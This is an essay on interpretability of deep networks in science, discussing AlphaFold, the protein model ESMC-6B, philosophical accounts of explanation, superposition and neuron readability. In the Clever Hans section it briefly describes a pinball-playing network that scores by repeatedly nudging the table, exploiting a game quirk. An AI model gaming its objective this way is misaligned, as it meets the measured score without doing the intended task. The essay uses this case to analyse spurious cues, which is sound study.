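# Why the Features Learned by Deep Neural Networks Resist Human Survey, and What That Means for Science

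## What a deep network learns and what it means to read it

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations. Millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, determine which output each input produces. A training procedure sets the parameters automatically, starting from random values and adjusting them over many examples until the outputs are close to correct. Scientists use such networks to predict protein shapes, weather and gene activity.

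A network that predicts well has usually learned to represent properties of its input that help with the prediction. Researchers call a property of the input a feature if the network represents it internally and can use it in its computation. A large network has a great many features, none of them labeled, and some may correspond to nothing that a scientist has yet thought of.

### AlphaFold 2

The best-known case is AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind built to predict protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids (also called residues), which come in twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, and much of the protein's function depends on that shape. Nielsen (2023) notes in *How is AI impacting science?* that finding the order of the amino acids costs cents, while finding the shape by experiment routinely takes months. Since 1994, a contest called CASP has measured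 how well computers can predict a protein's shape from its sequence. Every two years, its organisers hand out sequences whose structures nobody has published, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results.

At the fourteenth round of CASP, in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median error along the protein backbone of 0.96 ångström, against 2.8 for the next best method (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångström wide. Predictions for about two-thirds of the target proteins scored above 90 out of 100, a level at which CASP says the remaining differences are about the size of experimental error. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who were assessors, used AlphaFold 2's model to readily solve the structure of a membrane protein from X-ray data they had failed to interpret for almost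 a decade (2021, *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*). Predictions for single proteins have had little room to improve since. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, found no rise over three rounds in the share of predictions within 1 ångström, as one would expect if the predictions had reached the limit of the experiments.

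AlphaFold 2 outputs a position for every heavy atom and a confidence estimate for each residue. This output doesn't explain why a sequence forms a helix in one place and a sheet in another. To look inside the network, Jumper and colleagues trained a separate read-out for each of the 48 blocks in its main part, showing the structure it would have predicted had it stopped there. The network runs through these blocks four times, so this gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. For one bacterial protein, the final shape appeared within the first few layers. For a difficult protein from the SARS-CoV-2 virus, the network rearranged the pieces for many layers before settling. The intermediate structures show when the network settles on a prediction, but not which properties of the sequence led to it.

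Predicting a protein's shape correctly does not guarantee that the network has learned what holds the shape together. The 2025 review *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* tested AlphaFold 3, the successor system, on a small, well-studied protein with eight mutations added at once, each of which can by itself wreck the protein in the laboratory. The network still predicted the normal fold, and its confidence at the eight positions fell only from 97–99 to 77–94 out of 100.

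By contrast, the hydrophobic–polar lattice model, a much older and cruder model of folding, sorts amino acids into those that avoid water (H) and those that do not (P), and lays the chain out on a grid. It counts the pairs of H residues that sit side by side on the grid but are not neighbours in the chain. The energy is E = −εn, where n is the number of such pairs and ε is the strength of one contact, and the chain favours arrangements with low energy. Every symbol in that formula had a meaning before anyone ran the model. If the chain collapses with its H residues on the inside, we can see from the formula that this happens because burying them lowers E. The model cannot place a real protein's atoms, but *Navigating the landscape of protein folding and proteostasis*, a review of the field, still counts it as a source of fundamental insights into how proteins collapse.

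AlphaFold 2 has 93 million learned parameters, and no one ever assigned them meanings. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) distinguishes scientific models from networks on this basis, since researchers use the terms of a scientific model to represent properties of a system but do not use a network's individual parameters to represent anything. The distinction is slightly blurred in practice, because parts of AlphaFold 2's layout have an intended meaning even though the learned values do not. Its designers arranged some of its operations in triangles of residues because distances in space must obey the triangle inequality.

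Lupas and colleagues think it is a matter of semantics to object that a solution should bring understanding. That seems right for someone who only needs a protein's shape, and philosophers dispute how much opacity matters in other cases. But someone who wants to learn about folding from the network has to read it.

### Layers, neurons and activation vectors

A network computes in stages called layers, each made up of neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called a bias, and passes on the total, often after replacing a negative total with zero. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. An activation vector is the list of numbers a layer produces for one piece of input, such as one word or one amino acid.

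Suppose a network has to tell whether two charged amino acids attract each other. Its inputs are the two charges, a and b, each +1 or −1. The middle layer has two neurons:

n₁ = max(0, a − b)  n₂ = max(0, b − a)

and the output is n₁ + n₂. For a = +1 and b = −1 the activation vector of the middle layer is (2, 0) and the output is 2, meaning "attract". For two positive charges the activation vector is (0, 0) and the output is 0. A person can read this network in a minute. The neuron n₁ responds when the first charge is positive and the second negative, n₂ responds to the reverse, and either one is enough.

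Training can set those weights automatically. Suppose the middle layer is already right, but the output weight on n₁ is 0.5 instead of 1. For the pair (+1, −1), the output is then 1 instead of 2, so the squared error is 1. The slope of the error with respect to that weight is 2 × (1 − 2) × 2 = −4. The training procedure moves the weight a small step against the slope, here 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, which brings it to 0.7. The output rises to 1.4 and the squared error falls to 0.36. In a real network, the procedure adjusts every parameter this way at once and repeats the process over a huge number of examples. The only information it receives about opposite charge is the list of right answers.

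AlphaFold 2 acquired some of its abilities in the same way. Jumper and colleagues point out that it builds hydrogen bonds, the weak attractions that hold helices and sheets together, although they did not score it for doing so. Researchers have fully explained a stranger case. In 2022, as Nielsen recounts, Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum trained a one-layer network to add whole numbers modulo 113, so that totals start again from zero at 113 the way a clock does at twelve. They then spent weeks working out how it did so. The network represented x as a wave, e^(2πikx/113) for some whole number k, shifted that wave by y, and scored each possible answer z by how well a shift back by z cancelled the result. The product, e^(2πik(x+y−z)/113), equals 1 exactly when z is the correct sum. Nanda had not predicted this method or done anything to encourage it.

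It is an open question how much knowledge of this kind AlphaFold 2 acquired without being trained for it. In *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, Mehta (2026) smoothed and shrank the network's weights step by step and observed how its predictions broke down. For ubiquitin, a small protein, the internal contacts broke in the order that decades of folding experiments had established, although the network was never trained to reproduce that order. Random noise of the same size produced only broken chains. But for KaiB, a protein that switches between two folds, the same treatment never produced the fold that AlphaFold 2 normally misses. The study covered only three proteins, and the results differed among them.

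### Protein language models and ESMC-6B

AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures determined in laboratories, while a protein language model is a network trained only on amino acid sequences. The training procedure masks some of the residues in a sequence, has the network give a probability for each amino acid that might be in each masked position, and adjusts the network to raise the probability of the correct one.

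Even this narrow task can teach a network some biology, because the network can predict masked residues better if it represents facts about proteins. Residues that lie far apart in the chain but touch in the folded shape tend to evolve together, since a change in one often needs a matching change in the other. Nielsen describes how AlphaFold 2 can use these paired changes by comparing related sequences. A language model that has seen enough sequences can use the same pattern to fill in a mask.

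ESMC-6B, which the research organisation Biohub released in May 2026, is a large model of this type and is convenient to study. Biohub's official model description, *ESMC 6B hf*, lists 6 billion parameters and 80 layers. MultiMolecule's *esmc 6b* specifies that each layer yields an activation vector of 2,560 numbers for every amino acid in the sequence. The training data contained about 2.8 billion sequences from across all of life. Biohub's hypothesis is that training on so many sequences should cause a model to internalise the rules by which proteins fold, interact and function. Because this is a claim about what the 2,560 numbers contain, settling it requires examining the inside of the model.

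A separate network, ESMFold2, computes a protein's structure from ESMC-6B's activation vectors. In *Structure, Not Sequence*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied the older pair, ESM-2 and ESMFold, which divide the work in the same way. Properties of single residues could already be recovered from ESM-2, but adding features from ESMFold improved the detection of residues in contact by 0.32, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If ESMC-6B resembles its predecessor, much of the geometry of folding is computed in ESMFold2, and someone who reads only ESMC-6B may miss it.

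### Why the numbers do not explain themselves

Every part of ESMC-6B is open to inspection. The weights are public, and an option in Biohub's code returns the activation vectors of all 80 layers. For a single amino acid, that makes 80 × 2,560 = 204,800 numbers. For Biohub's example, the 238-residue green fluorescent protein, it makes about 49 million, and looking at one per second would take a year and a half. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen (2026) contrasts networks with physics, where a theory may fail to match the material thing it describes. A network consists entirely of mathematics and code, so there is no such gap, and the limits on prediction come mostly from how hard the system is to understand.

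More patience would not remove the difficulty, and the two-charge example shows why. Here is a second network for the same task, with different weights:

n₁ = max(0, a + b)  n₂ = max(0, −a − b)  output = 2 − n₁ − n₂

| Charges (a, b) | Difference network: activation vector, output | Sum network: activation vector, output |
|---|---|---|
| (+1, −1) | (2, 0), 2 | (0, 0), 2 |
| (−1, +1) | (0, 2), 2 | (0, 0), 2 |
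| (+1, +1) | (0, 0), 0 | (2, 0), 0 |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0), 0 | (0, 2), 0 |

The outputs agree in every case, so no test of the predictions could tell the networks apart. Yet the activation vector (2, 0) means "positive, then negative" in the difference network and "both positive" in the sum network. The vector's meaning comes from which inputs produce it and what the later layers do with it.

A reader can trace both in the toy networks because the inputs already have names. In ESMC-6B, the inputs to layer 60 are the outputs of layer 59, which have no names either, and the same is true of each earlier layer back to the sequence. A feature also doesn't need its own neuron. Many researchers suspect that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap, a hypothesis called superposition.

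### Displaying, inspecting and surveying

"Reading a network" can mean at least three different things, and success at one is easy to mistake for success at another.

Displaying the features means presenting them as a list, a map or a searchable page, which a person can browse without understanding any of them. Such displays are now routine. Biohub's *A world model of protein biology* describes a collection of about 16,000 features for ESMC-6B, each with a short machine-written summary. Biohub obtained them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activation vectors from a few entries of a long list.

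Inspecting a feature means finding out what it responds to and what the network does with it. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, did this for electric charge in three networks that predict protein structure. They averaged the activation vectors of positively charged residues, subtracted the average for negatively charged ones, and took the difference as the network's direction for charge. Then they picked proteins with two neighbouring helices, added the direction along one helix and subtracted it along the other, and left the amino acid sequence unchanged. All three networks then predicted hairpins, pairs of strands lying side by side, where the helices had been. When they gave both strands of an existing hairpin the same charge, the strands moved about 10 ångström apart. Random changes of matching size had weaker effects. This is good evidence that the networks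 use charge to predict how a protein folds. But Lu and colleagues could look for charge because they already knew about it, and nobody can search this way for a feature they haven't thought of.

Surveying a network's features means going through all of them, understanding each, and grasping how they fit together. The features and the relations among them make up the network's feature space. Surveying the two-charge network takes a minute. Surveying the network that adds modulo 113 took two people weeks, even though it had only one layer and one task.

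The work of Liu and colleagues gives an idea of how far it is from there to a working scientific model. They extracted features at five of the 48 blocks in ESMFold's folding network and used a language model to label 8,567 of them. They also traced how some of the features feed into others from block to block, which begins to address how the parts fit together. For a survey, though, a person would still have to understand each feature.

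## Deciding whether a scientific use requires reading the network

A full survey of a large network is a long way off, but many scientists who use such a network don't need one. Suppose that ESMC-6B, given an enzyme with one position masked, puts nearly all the probability on a single amino acid, histidine. An engineer redesigning the enzyme can leave that position unchanged. A biochemist can guess that the histidine holds a metal ion in place, then replace the histidine and measure whether the enzyme still binds the metal. Someone else may want to use what the network has learned to explain why the enzyme needs a histidine there.

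The engineer relies on a prediction, the biochemist draws a hypothesis from one, and the last scientist wants an explanation. Philosophers who disagree about whether opaque networks are useful for science often have different uses in mind.

### Relying on a prediction

The engineer needs the prediction to be right, and can check how often such predictions are right by comparing them with laboratory results. Structural biologists came to trust AlphaFold 2 this way. But a high success rate is evidence only about cases like the ones tested.

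Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues from its trainer. Machine-learning researchers speak of a Clever Hans problem when a network scores well by using a cue that correlates with the right answer in the training and test data but not elsewhere. Boge gives the example of a network that played a video pinball game better than people do. Lapuschkin and colleagues traced which parts of the screen had contributed to its moves and found that the flippers had not. The network steered the ball next to a high-scoring switch, then nudged the table so that the ball rolled over the switch again and again. This works in the video game, but a real pinball machine would tilt after a few hard shoves and the player would lose.

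Particle physicists face a similar difficulty when they train networks on simulated collisions to recognise particles that nobody has yet found. Each simulation assumes a mass for the new particle, so the network may depend on that mass and miss a particle with a different one. Physicists can penalise the network during training if its output correlates with the mass, but they must first suspect that it depends on the mass.

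Looking inside a network can expose a cue like this, but so can examining its mistakes. *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022) discusses Deep Patient, a network trained on the records of more than 700,000 hospital patients to predict 78 diseases. It did surprisingly badly on uncomplicated diabetes. Its makers guessed that because doctors screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, having had the test does little to predict who will fall ill. This suggests that for other diseases the network relied partly on doctors' earlier decisions to order a test.

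The engineer doesn't need to read ESMC-6B if its predictions have been accurate for similar enzymes. If the enzyme is unlike any the model was tested on, past accuracy is weak evidence that the new prediction is right, so the engineer has to run new tests or find out what the prediction depends on.

### Getting a hypothesis to test by other means

Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that opacity does little harm when a network's output only guides the search for an idea. The argument relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with a claim, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. Scientists have always taken ideas from thought experiments and rules of thumb, then supported those ideas with other evidence. Duede gives two cases in which researchers used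 a network in the same way.

One comes from the mathematics of knots. A knot here is a closed loop in space, and mathematicians describe it with numbers that stay the same however one bends the loop. Some of these numbers come from geometry and others from algebra. Davies and colleagues suspected that the geometric ones were connected to an algebraic one, the signature σ, but had only a vague idea how. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric numbers. It was right about 78% of the time, where chance would give 25%, so there was probably a connection to look for. They then measured how strongly the network's error depended on each input, and three inputs stood out. These make up two quantities, μ and λ, that describe the geometry close to the knot. From them the mathematicians built a new quantity, slope = Re(λ/μ), where Re means the real part of a complex number,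 and guessed a formula that linked it to the signature. They constructed knots that broke the first version of the formula, and repaired it into a theorem:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here c is a constant, vol(K) is a volume associated with the knot K, and inj(K) measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. The theorem limits how far the slope can differ from twice the signature. Its proof doesn't use the network, so the theorem would still hold even if the network turned out to be full of errors.

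In the other case, DeVries and colleagues divided the ground into blocks and trained a network to predict which blocks would have an aftershock within a year of a main shock. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. The network's map of likely aftershocks also looked little like the theory's. The researchers compared the network's map with known physical quantities and found that three accounted for nearly all of the variation in it. Seismologists had not thought these three relevant, and one of them was the maximum change in shear stress. A theory that includes these quantities still needs physical arguments and successful predictions of its own.

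One could object that picking out the three important inputs in the knot case was already a way of reading the network. Duede replies that the inputs had meanings from the start, and that the mathematicians could have found the important ones by trying combinations of inputs, only more slowly. That seems right, but it also shows a limit of the argument. The mathematicians chose among inputs that had names, and the seismologists went through a list of quantities that physics had already defined, so neither method would find a property that nobody has thought of.

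Duede thinks opacity matters when researchers treat the output itself as the finding, and counts protein folding among these cases. In Duede's view, a good record on test data then falls short of what most disciplines demand. That standard is too strict for AlphaFold 2, given its results at CASP, an independent test of protein structure prediction. It is more convincing where no such test exists.

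### Explaining a phenomenon

Sullivan argues that even for explanation, opacity is not the main obstacle. She starts with a simple model from 1971, in which Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After several rounds the board had separated into clusters. The model shows how a city could become segregated even if its residents have only mild preferences about their neighbours. Finding out whether real cities became segregated this way required evidence about those cities, which nobody could get by studying the coins more closely. Tests did not provide even some limited evidence that preferences play a part until the early 1990s. Sullivan calls this lack of scientific evidence for the link between a model and the phenomenon "link uncertainty".

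She then compares three networks that are about equally opaque. The first recognises melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already know a great deal about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so the network can help to explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least on the white skin that makes up most of its training data. Deep patient provides less understanding than the melanoma network but more than the third, because much less is known about why its predictors go with the diseases. The third network used photographs from a dating site. Given five pictures of each person, it could tell 91% of the time which of two men identified as gay, and 83% of the time for women. Its makers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network was relying partly on grooming and on how people pose for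 dating profiles, and there is other evidence against the theory. Since all three networks are about equally opaque, Sullivan concludes that the differences in understanding must come from the link.

The comparison shows that the link matters, but not that looking inside the network is unnecessary, because the objection to the third network depends on knowing that it used grooming. Sullivan accepts that a network would give little understanding if people knew only its inputs and outputs. She relies on rough methods such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that mattered most to the result.

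Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, asks more directly what it takes to understand why something happened. Drawing on the main philosophical accounts of explanation, he arrives at five conditions:

1. The person has an explanation. This is an argument that leads to the phenomenon without irrelevant information, and that also does something more than predict, such as stating a law, a cause or a mechanism.
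2. The explanation is correct, at least in its central respects.
3. The person accepts it.
4. The person can work with it, for example by inferring what would have happened if the circumstances had been slightly different.
5. The person has good reasons for accepting it.

A scientist who has trained a network on weather data and used it to predict a thunderstorm can write the prediction as an argument: the input correctly describes today's weather; the weather develops according to f, the function the network computes; so there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow. Nothing is wrong with this argument, but it contains no visible law or cause. A conventional weather simulation gives an argument of the same form, except that its programmers put the Navier–Stokes equations, the laws of fluid flow, into the second premise. The network's f may contain something equivalent to those laws or only a large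 set of correlations, and the scientist can't tell which. While the first condition is unsettled, the others can't be met either, because nobody can use or justify an explanation they can't state.

This is also Beisbart's answer to Sullivan. Strong evidence for the link may show that a network tracks the right correlations without showing whether it contains an explanation. The answer holds up well against her best example, a network that recognises melanomas. Such a network can support a decision to operate, but it doesn't explain why the melanoma grew.

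Beisbart does allow for a way to learn about causes without looking inside the model. Knüsel and Baumberger trained a model (a simpler kind than a deep network) on the factors that warm or cool the Earth, then ran it with and without the human contribution. It reproduced the observed warming only with that contribution, which suggests that this is one of the causes. The method works if the model follows the real dependencies accurately, and if the input being changed does not in reality vary with some other cause missing from the data. One has to know a fair amount about the phenomenon to be sure of that. Even then, the method identifies a single cause without the mechanism that connects it to the temperature.

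The other way is to find the explanation inside the network. Lemos and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of the planets, then searched for a short formula that would reproduce what one part of the network computed. They found Newton's law of gravitation. However, Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out", because they had built the network so that certain parts stood for forces between two bodies, and had assumed two of Newton's laws of motion from the start.

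In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval doubts that finding known properties inside an ordinary network is enough. Scientists usually learn from a model by reasoning about its parts, such as the contacts in the lattice model of folding. Kieval calls giving these parts a meaning "characterization", and finds that people who build and use general-purpose networks don't do it. They read the output and conclude that it is true of the world. The word "representation" would hardly mean anything if every device with reliable outputs counted as representing its target.

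Kieval objects that supplying the meanings afterwards, by showing that the network uses a certain property, explains the network's output but not the phenomenon. For instance, the experiments of Lu and colleagues showed that networks use electric charge, but our knowledge that charge also affects how real proteins fold comes from chemistry. If the networks had used a property unknown to chemists, the same experiments would not have shown what role it plays in real proteins.

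Kieval is more hopeful about networks whose designers have built in knowledge of the subject, such as AlphaFold 2 with its operations on triangles of residues. Such constraints give some reason to think that the network has learned real structure, even if nobody can say what it has learned. ESMC-6B offers less support of this kind, since it works on sequences alone and has no distances to constrain. The constraints don't provide a stated explanation in either case, so Beisbart's first condition remains unmet until someone reads the network.

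### When a network succeeds for reasons nobody can name

Boge argues that scientists may not recognise what a network uses when they find it, despite the hope so far that they would. On this account, the cause would be the same ability that makes networks successful.

Boge begins with what networks have in place of concepts, which he calls functional concept proxies. A person with the concept of a tree can use it to recognise trees, draw them, and reason about where they grow. A functional concept proxy is something in a network that plays the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks, but not in some task outside that set. Bau and colleagues found neurons in an image-generating network that were active when it drew trees. As they set more of these neurons to zero, the trees disappeared from the pictures. But the network also had neurons that produced meaningless smudges. Boge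 uses the word "proxy" because he thinks nobody with a real concept of a bed would connect beds with smudges.

The next step is to show that networks owe their success to these proxies. Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out a hypothetical particle in simulated collisions. The inputs did not include the particle's mass, although one can calculate it from them. The researchers then reweighted the collisions so that the mass no longer helped to tell the particle from the background. In the simpler of two simulations, the network's performance fell to chance. In the other, it fell to chance once they had also removed a second quantity, which reflects the different directions in which electrons and positrons fly off, so the network had evidently been using both. Iten and colleagues got a similar result with SciNet, a network that had to compress a pendulum's past positions into three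 numbers and predict its future positions from them. One number tracked the pendulum's damping, another tracked its spring constant, and the third was hardly active.

In these examples the proxies match concepts that physicists already had, but nothing in the training requires this. Noise too faint for people to notice can make a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon, so the network must be using patterns that people don't see. Ilyas and colleagues argue that many such patterns are real regularities that carry over to new data. Iten and colleagues could identify SciNet's two numbers because they knew which constants to plot them against. If nobody had a concept for a feature, there would be nothing to plot it against. Physicists arrived at ideas such as spin and entanglement only after a long back-and-forth between theory and evidence, so an equally strange idea is unlikely to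 be obvious from a list of activations.

In what Boge calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem, a network uses a feature that people find hard or impossible to recognise, but that is present throughout a large body of data and very useful for prediction. Researchers would then lack the concepts to understand why the network succeeds or to build their own theory that predicts as well.

A Clever Hans network and an Actually Smart Hans network can look the same to a researcher, since both score well by using something the researcher did not expect. A real regularity should continue to hold when irrelevant circumstances change, whereas the pinball trick stops working on a real table. Dismissing every unfamiliar feature as a spurious cue therefore risks throwing away a discovery, but accepting them all would let in many spurious cues. Only further tests can separate the two, and it is hard to design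 a test for a feature that one can't describe.

All of the scientific examples above involve concepts that physicists already had, since otherwise nobody could have identified them. Inferring that networks also learn features we have no name for is therefore an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. Boge says that networks don't have to succeed by learning such features, and that interpretation methods can help to some extent. He expects these methods to struggle when a network's success depends on many new concepts at once.

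### The assumption behind any reading

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture the opposite in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. According to their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand the algorithms a network has learned if the network generalises, meaning that it does well on new cases because it has picked up structure in its training data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the causal steps inside it, would be hopeless without this principle. The network that adds modulo 113 supports the principle, though it is a very small case.

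They hold that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which the reader has to recover. So they distinguish between an account that gives the same outputs as the network and one that also matches its internal steps. A description of the difference network in the previous section would give the same outputs as the sum network but would not match its internal steps.

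Boge and Ayonrinde and Jaburi could all be right, because people may be able to understand an algorithm only after developing concepts they lack today. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader starts with. An Actually Smart Hans could then be a network that people will understand once somebody works out the missing concept, as physicists eventually did with quantum mechanics. It would refute the principle only if no human could ever form that concept, and there is no obvious way to know this in advance.

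Inspecting a single feature requires assuming only that this feature is understandable. Surveying the whole network takes more optimism, because one has to assume that all the features, and how they fit together, are understandable.

### A rule for choosing

A scientific use requires reading the network if its conclusion depends on how the network reached its output. This is true of explanations that cite what the network has learned, but not of the knot theorem.

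| Use | What the scientist has to show | Reading required |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on predictions in familiar conditions | Similar predictions have proved right on new cases | None |
| Relying on predictions in new conditions | The predictions don't depend on a cue that is absent there | Inspect the features that matter most, or test again in the new conditions |
| Getting a hypothesis from inputs and outputs | The hypothesis is true, on independent evidence | None |
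| Getting a hypothesis from an unnamed feature | The hypothesis is true, on independent evidence | Display the features to find candidates, then inspect one closely enough to know what to test |
| Explaining a phenomenon with what the network has learned | The network uses the feature, and the corresponding property matters in nature | Inspect the features behind the prediction, then study the phenomenon itself |
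| Claiming to know everything the network has learned | No important feature or relation is missing | Survey |

The biochemist can test the histidine in the laboratory without reading the network. The scientist who wants to explain the prediction has to find the features that raise the histidine's probability, change them to confirm that ESMC-6B uses them, and then show that the histidine plays the corresponding role in the enzyme. The first step is deciding which of the network's activations to look at.

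## Choosing what to inspect: neurons, directions or groups of directions

Before looking for the features behind the histidine, the scientist has to decide what counts as a single item inside ESMC-6B. Each layer produces 2,560 numbers for the histidine, which together form an activation vector. The simplest approach is to study each number separately, but Biohub looked for directions. A direction assigns a weight to each number in the vector. Multiplying the numbers by their weights and adding the results shows how far the vector points in that direction. Studying one number alone means giving it a weight of 1 and all the others a weight of 0. Some properties may need several directions, as a place on a map needs two coordinates.

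The choice of what to inspect affects how many features there seem to be. A layer of ESMC-6B has 2,560 individual numbers, Biohub's collection lists about 16,000 directions, and in principle there is room for billions. The choice also affects how easy the features seem to interpret, because a property with one clear direction may show up only faintly in each of several hundred numbers.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

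If each neuron corresponded to one feature, a list of neurons would be a list of features. Researchers have found some neurons like this, but one well-known neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic, and a reader can't tell from its activation alone which of them is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reported that neurons matching a clean feature seemed rare in large language models.

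Their explanation was superposition, in which features share neurons by having overlapping directions. For example, three features can share two numbers if they point in these directions:

A: (1, 0)  B: (−0.5, 0.87)  C: (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the feature's corresponding number, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the stored vector is (1, 0), and the checks for A, B and C correctly give 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the checks give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. The scheme works well only if the features rarely occur together. Someone who looks only at the first stored number will see it rise with A and fall with B and C, and will conclude that it is polysemantic.

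Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would learn superposition, which means storing more features than they have numbers to hold them. Each network compressed a list of made-up features x into a shorter list h = Wx, then rebuilt x as x′ = max(0, Wᵀh + b). Training set the weights W and the constants b. In one case, the network had five features and two numbers to store them in. When the features were usually present, it kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were usually absent, it stored more than two, even though they interfered with one another. Networks without the step that replaces negative totals with zero never did this. Training can therefore produce superposition, although Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

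The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons can arise in ways other than superposition. Suppose a network has two neurons and stores two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons then respond to both features, yet there are only as many features as neurons, and rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them. The distinction affects how many features a survey would have to cover. If a layer's features are merely rotated, there are at most as many as there are neurons, but if they are in superposition, there could be far more.

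### How many directions fit in a layer

Geometry gives a rough idea of how many more. The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap, and is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. In d dimensions, only d directions can all be at right angles to one another. But suppose that the network can tolerate cosines between -e and e, and that we draw N directions at random.

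The chance that any two of them overlap by more than e is at most about 2 exp(−de²/2). There are about N²/2 pairs, so we should expect at most N² exp(−de²/2) pairs with too much overlap. If this number is below 1, at least some draws contain no such pair. Solving for N gives

N ≈ exp(de²/4)

For the 2,560 dimensions of ESMC-6B, the results are:

| Largest overlap tolerated (e) | Directions from a random draw |
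|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 600 |
| 0.15 | about 1.8 million |
| 0.20 | about 130 billion |

Doubling the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the number of directions by a factor of about 200 million. At 0.1, the formula gives fewer directions than the 2,560 that fit at exact right angles, because it counts what a random draw can supply, and a careful arrangement can fit more.

The number of features active at once limits the network more than the total number it stores. Two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.02, but the small overlaps add up. If k unrelated features are active at equal strength, they disturb the reading of another feature by roughly √(k/2,560) of its full strength, which is 0.2 for 100 active features and 0.5 for 640. A layer could therefore have a direction for each of a billion features, as long as only a few dozen were active at any one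 amino acid. This calculation shows that a layer has room for that many features, but not whether ESMC-6B uses that room.

### Neurons and the stream they write to

The 2,560 numbers belong to the model's residual stream and are not neurons in the strict sense. ESMC-6B is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the sequence, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers. Each layer contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which takes the stream as input and computes a longer internal list, whose entries are the neurons. Each neuron adds its own fixed direction to the stream, in proportion to its activation.

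The individual numbers in the residual stream depend on an arbitrary choice of axes. Rotating all the axes and adjusting the weights to match would leave the network's behavior unchanged. Neurons differ because each goes through its own nonlinear step, so mixing them beforehand would change the result. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes fixed in this way a privileged basis, and they usually reserve the word "neuron" for the axes of such a basis.

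Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that this distinction matters a lot in practice. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The parents" and measured how strongly it preferred "are" to "is". Then they estimated how much each unit contributed to the preference, kept the units that contributed most, and set the rest to their average values. They had to keep about 100 times as many units when the units were the numbers that the MLP blocks write to the stream as when they were neurons. With a better estimation method, keeping about 200 neurons preserved the preference almost completely, and setting those 200 to their average values nearly removed it. Neurons did about as well here as features from sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had adopted because they thought neurons were too tangled. But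 the sentences followed four simple templates, and the researchers knew in advance that the model had to track singular and plural.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons. She reasons partly that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and partly that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. According to the *Neuron Persona Library*, a website about the language model Qwen3-8B, the model has 442,368 neurons across 36 layers, and all of them write to a stream only 4,096 numbers wide. If Linsefors is right, the packing calculation is relevant to the stream, and neurons could still be fairly easy to read.

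### The return to neurons in 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic examples of tangled neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of those examples.

One of these examples was a circuit in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, where a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next layer. Cammarata and a colleague, Chris Olah, had thought the network was storing the car feature in an unused combination of dog neurons so that a later layer could read it. But Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. Cammarata never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

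The last layer of InceptionV1 had also seemed hopeless, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements in deep network design, keeping its size and training data the same. After that, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata then trained versions that differed in size by a factor of up to 300. If networks combine unrelated features when they run short of neurons, as superposition holds, the small versions should have mixed features the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general, where larger versions had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This departure from the prediction is the best evidence in the essay, but it comes from image networks, and a person had to judge which neurons were interpretable.

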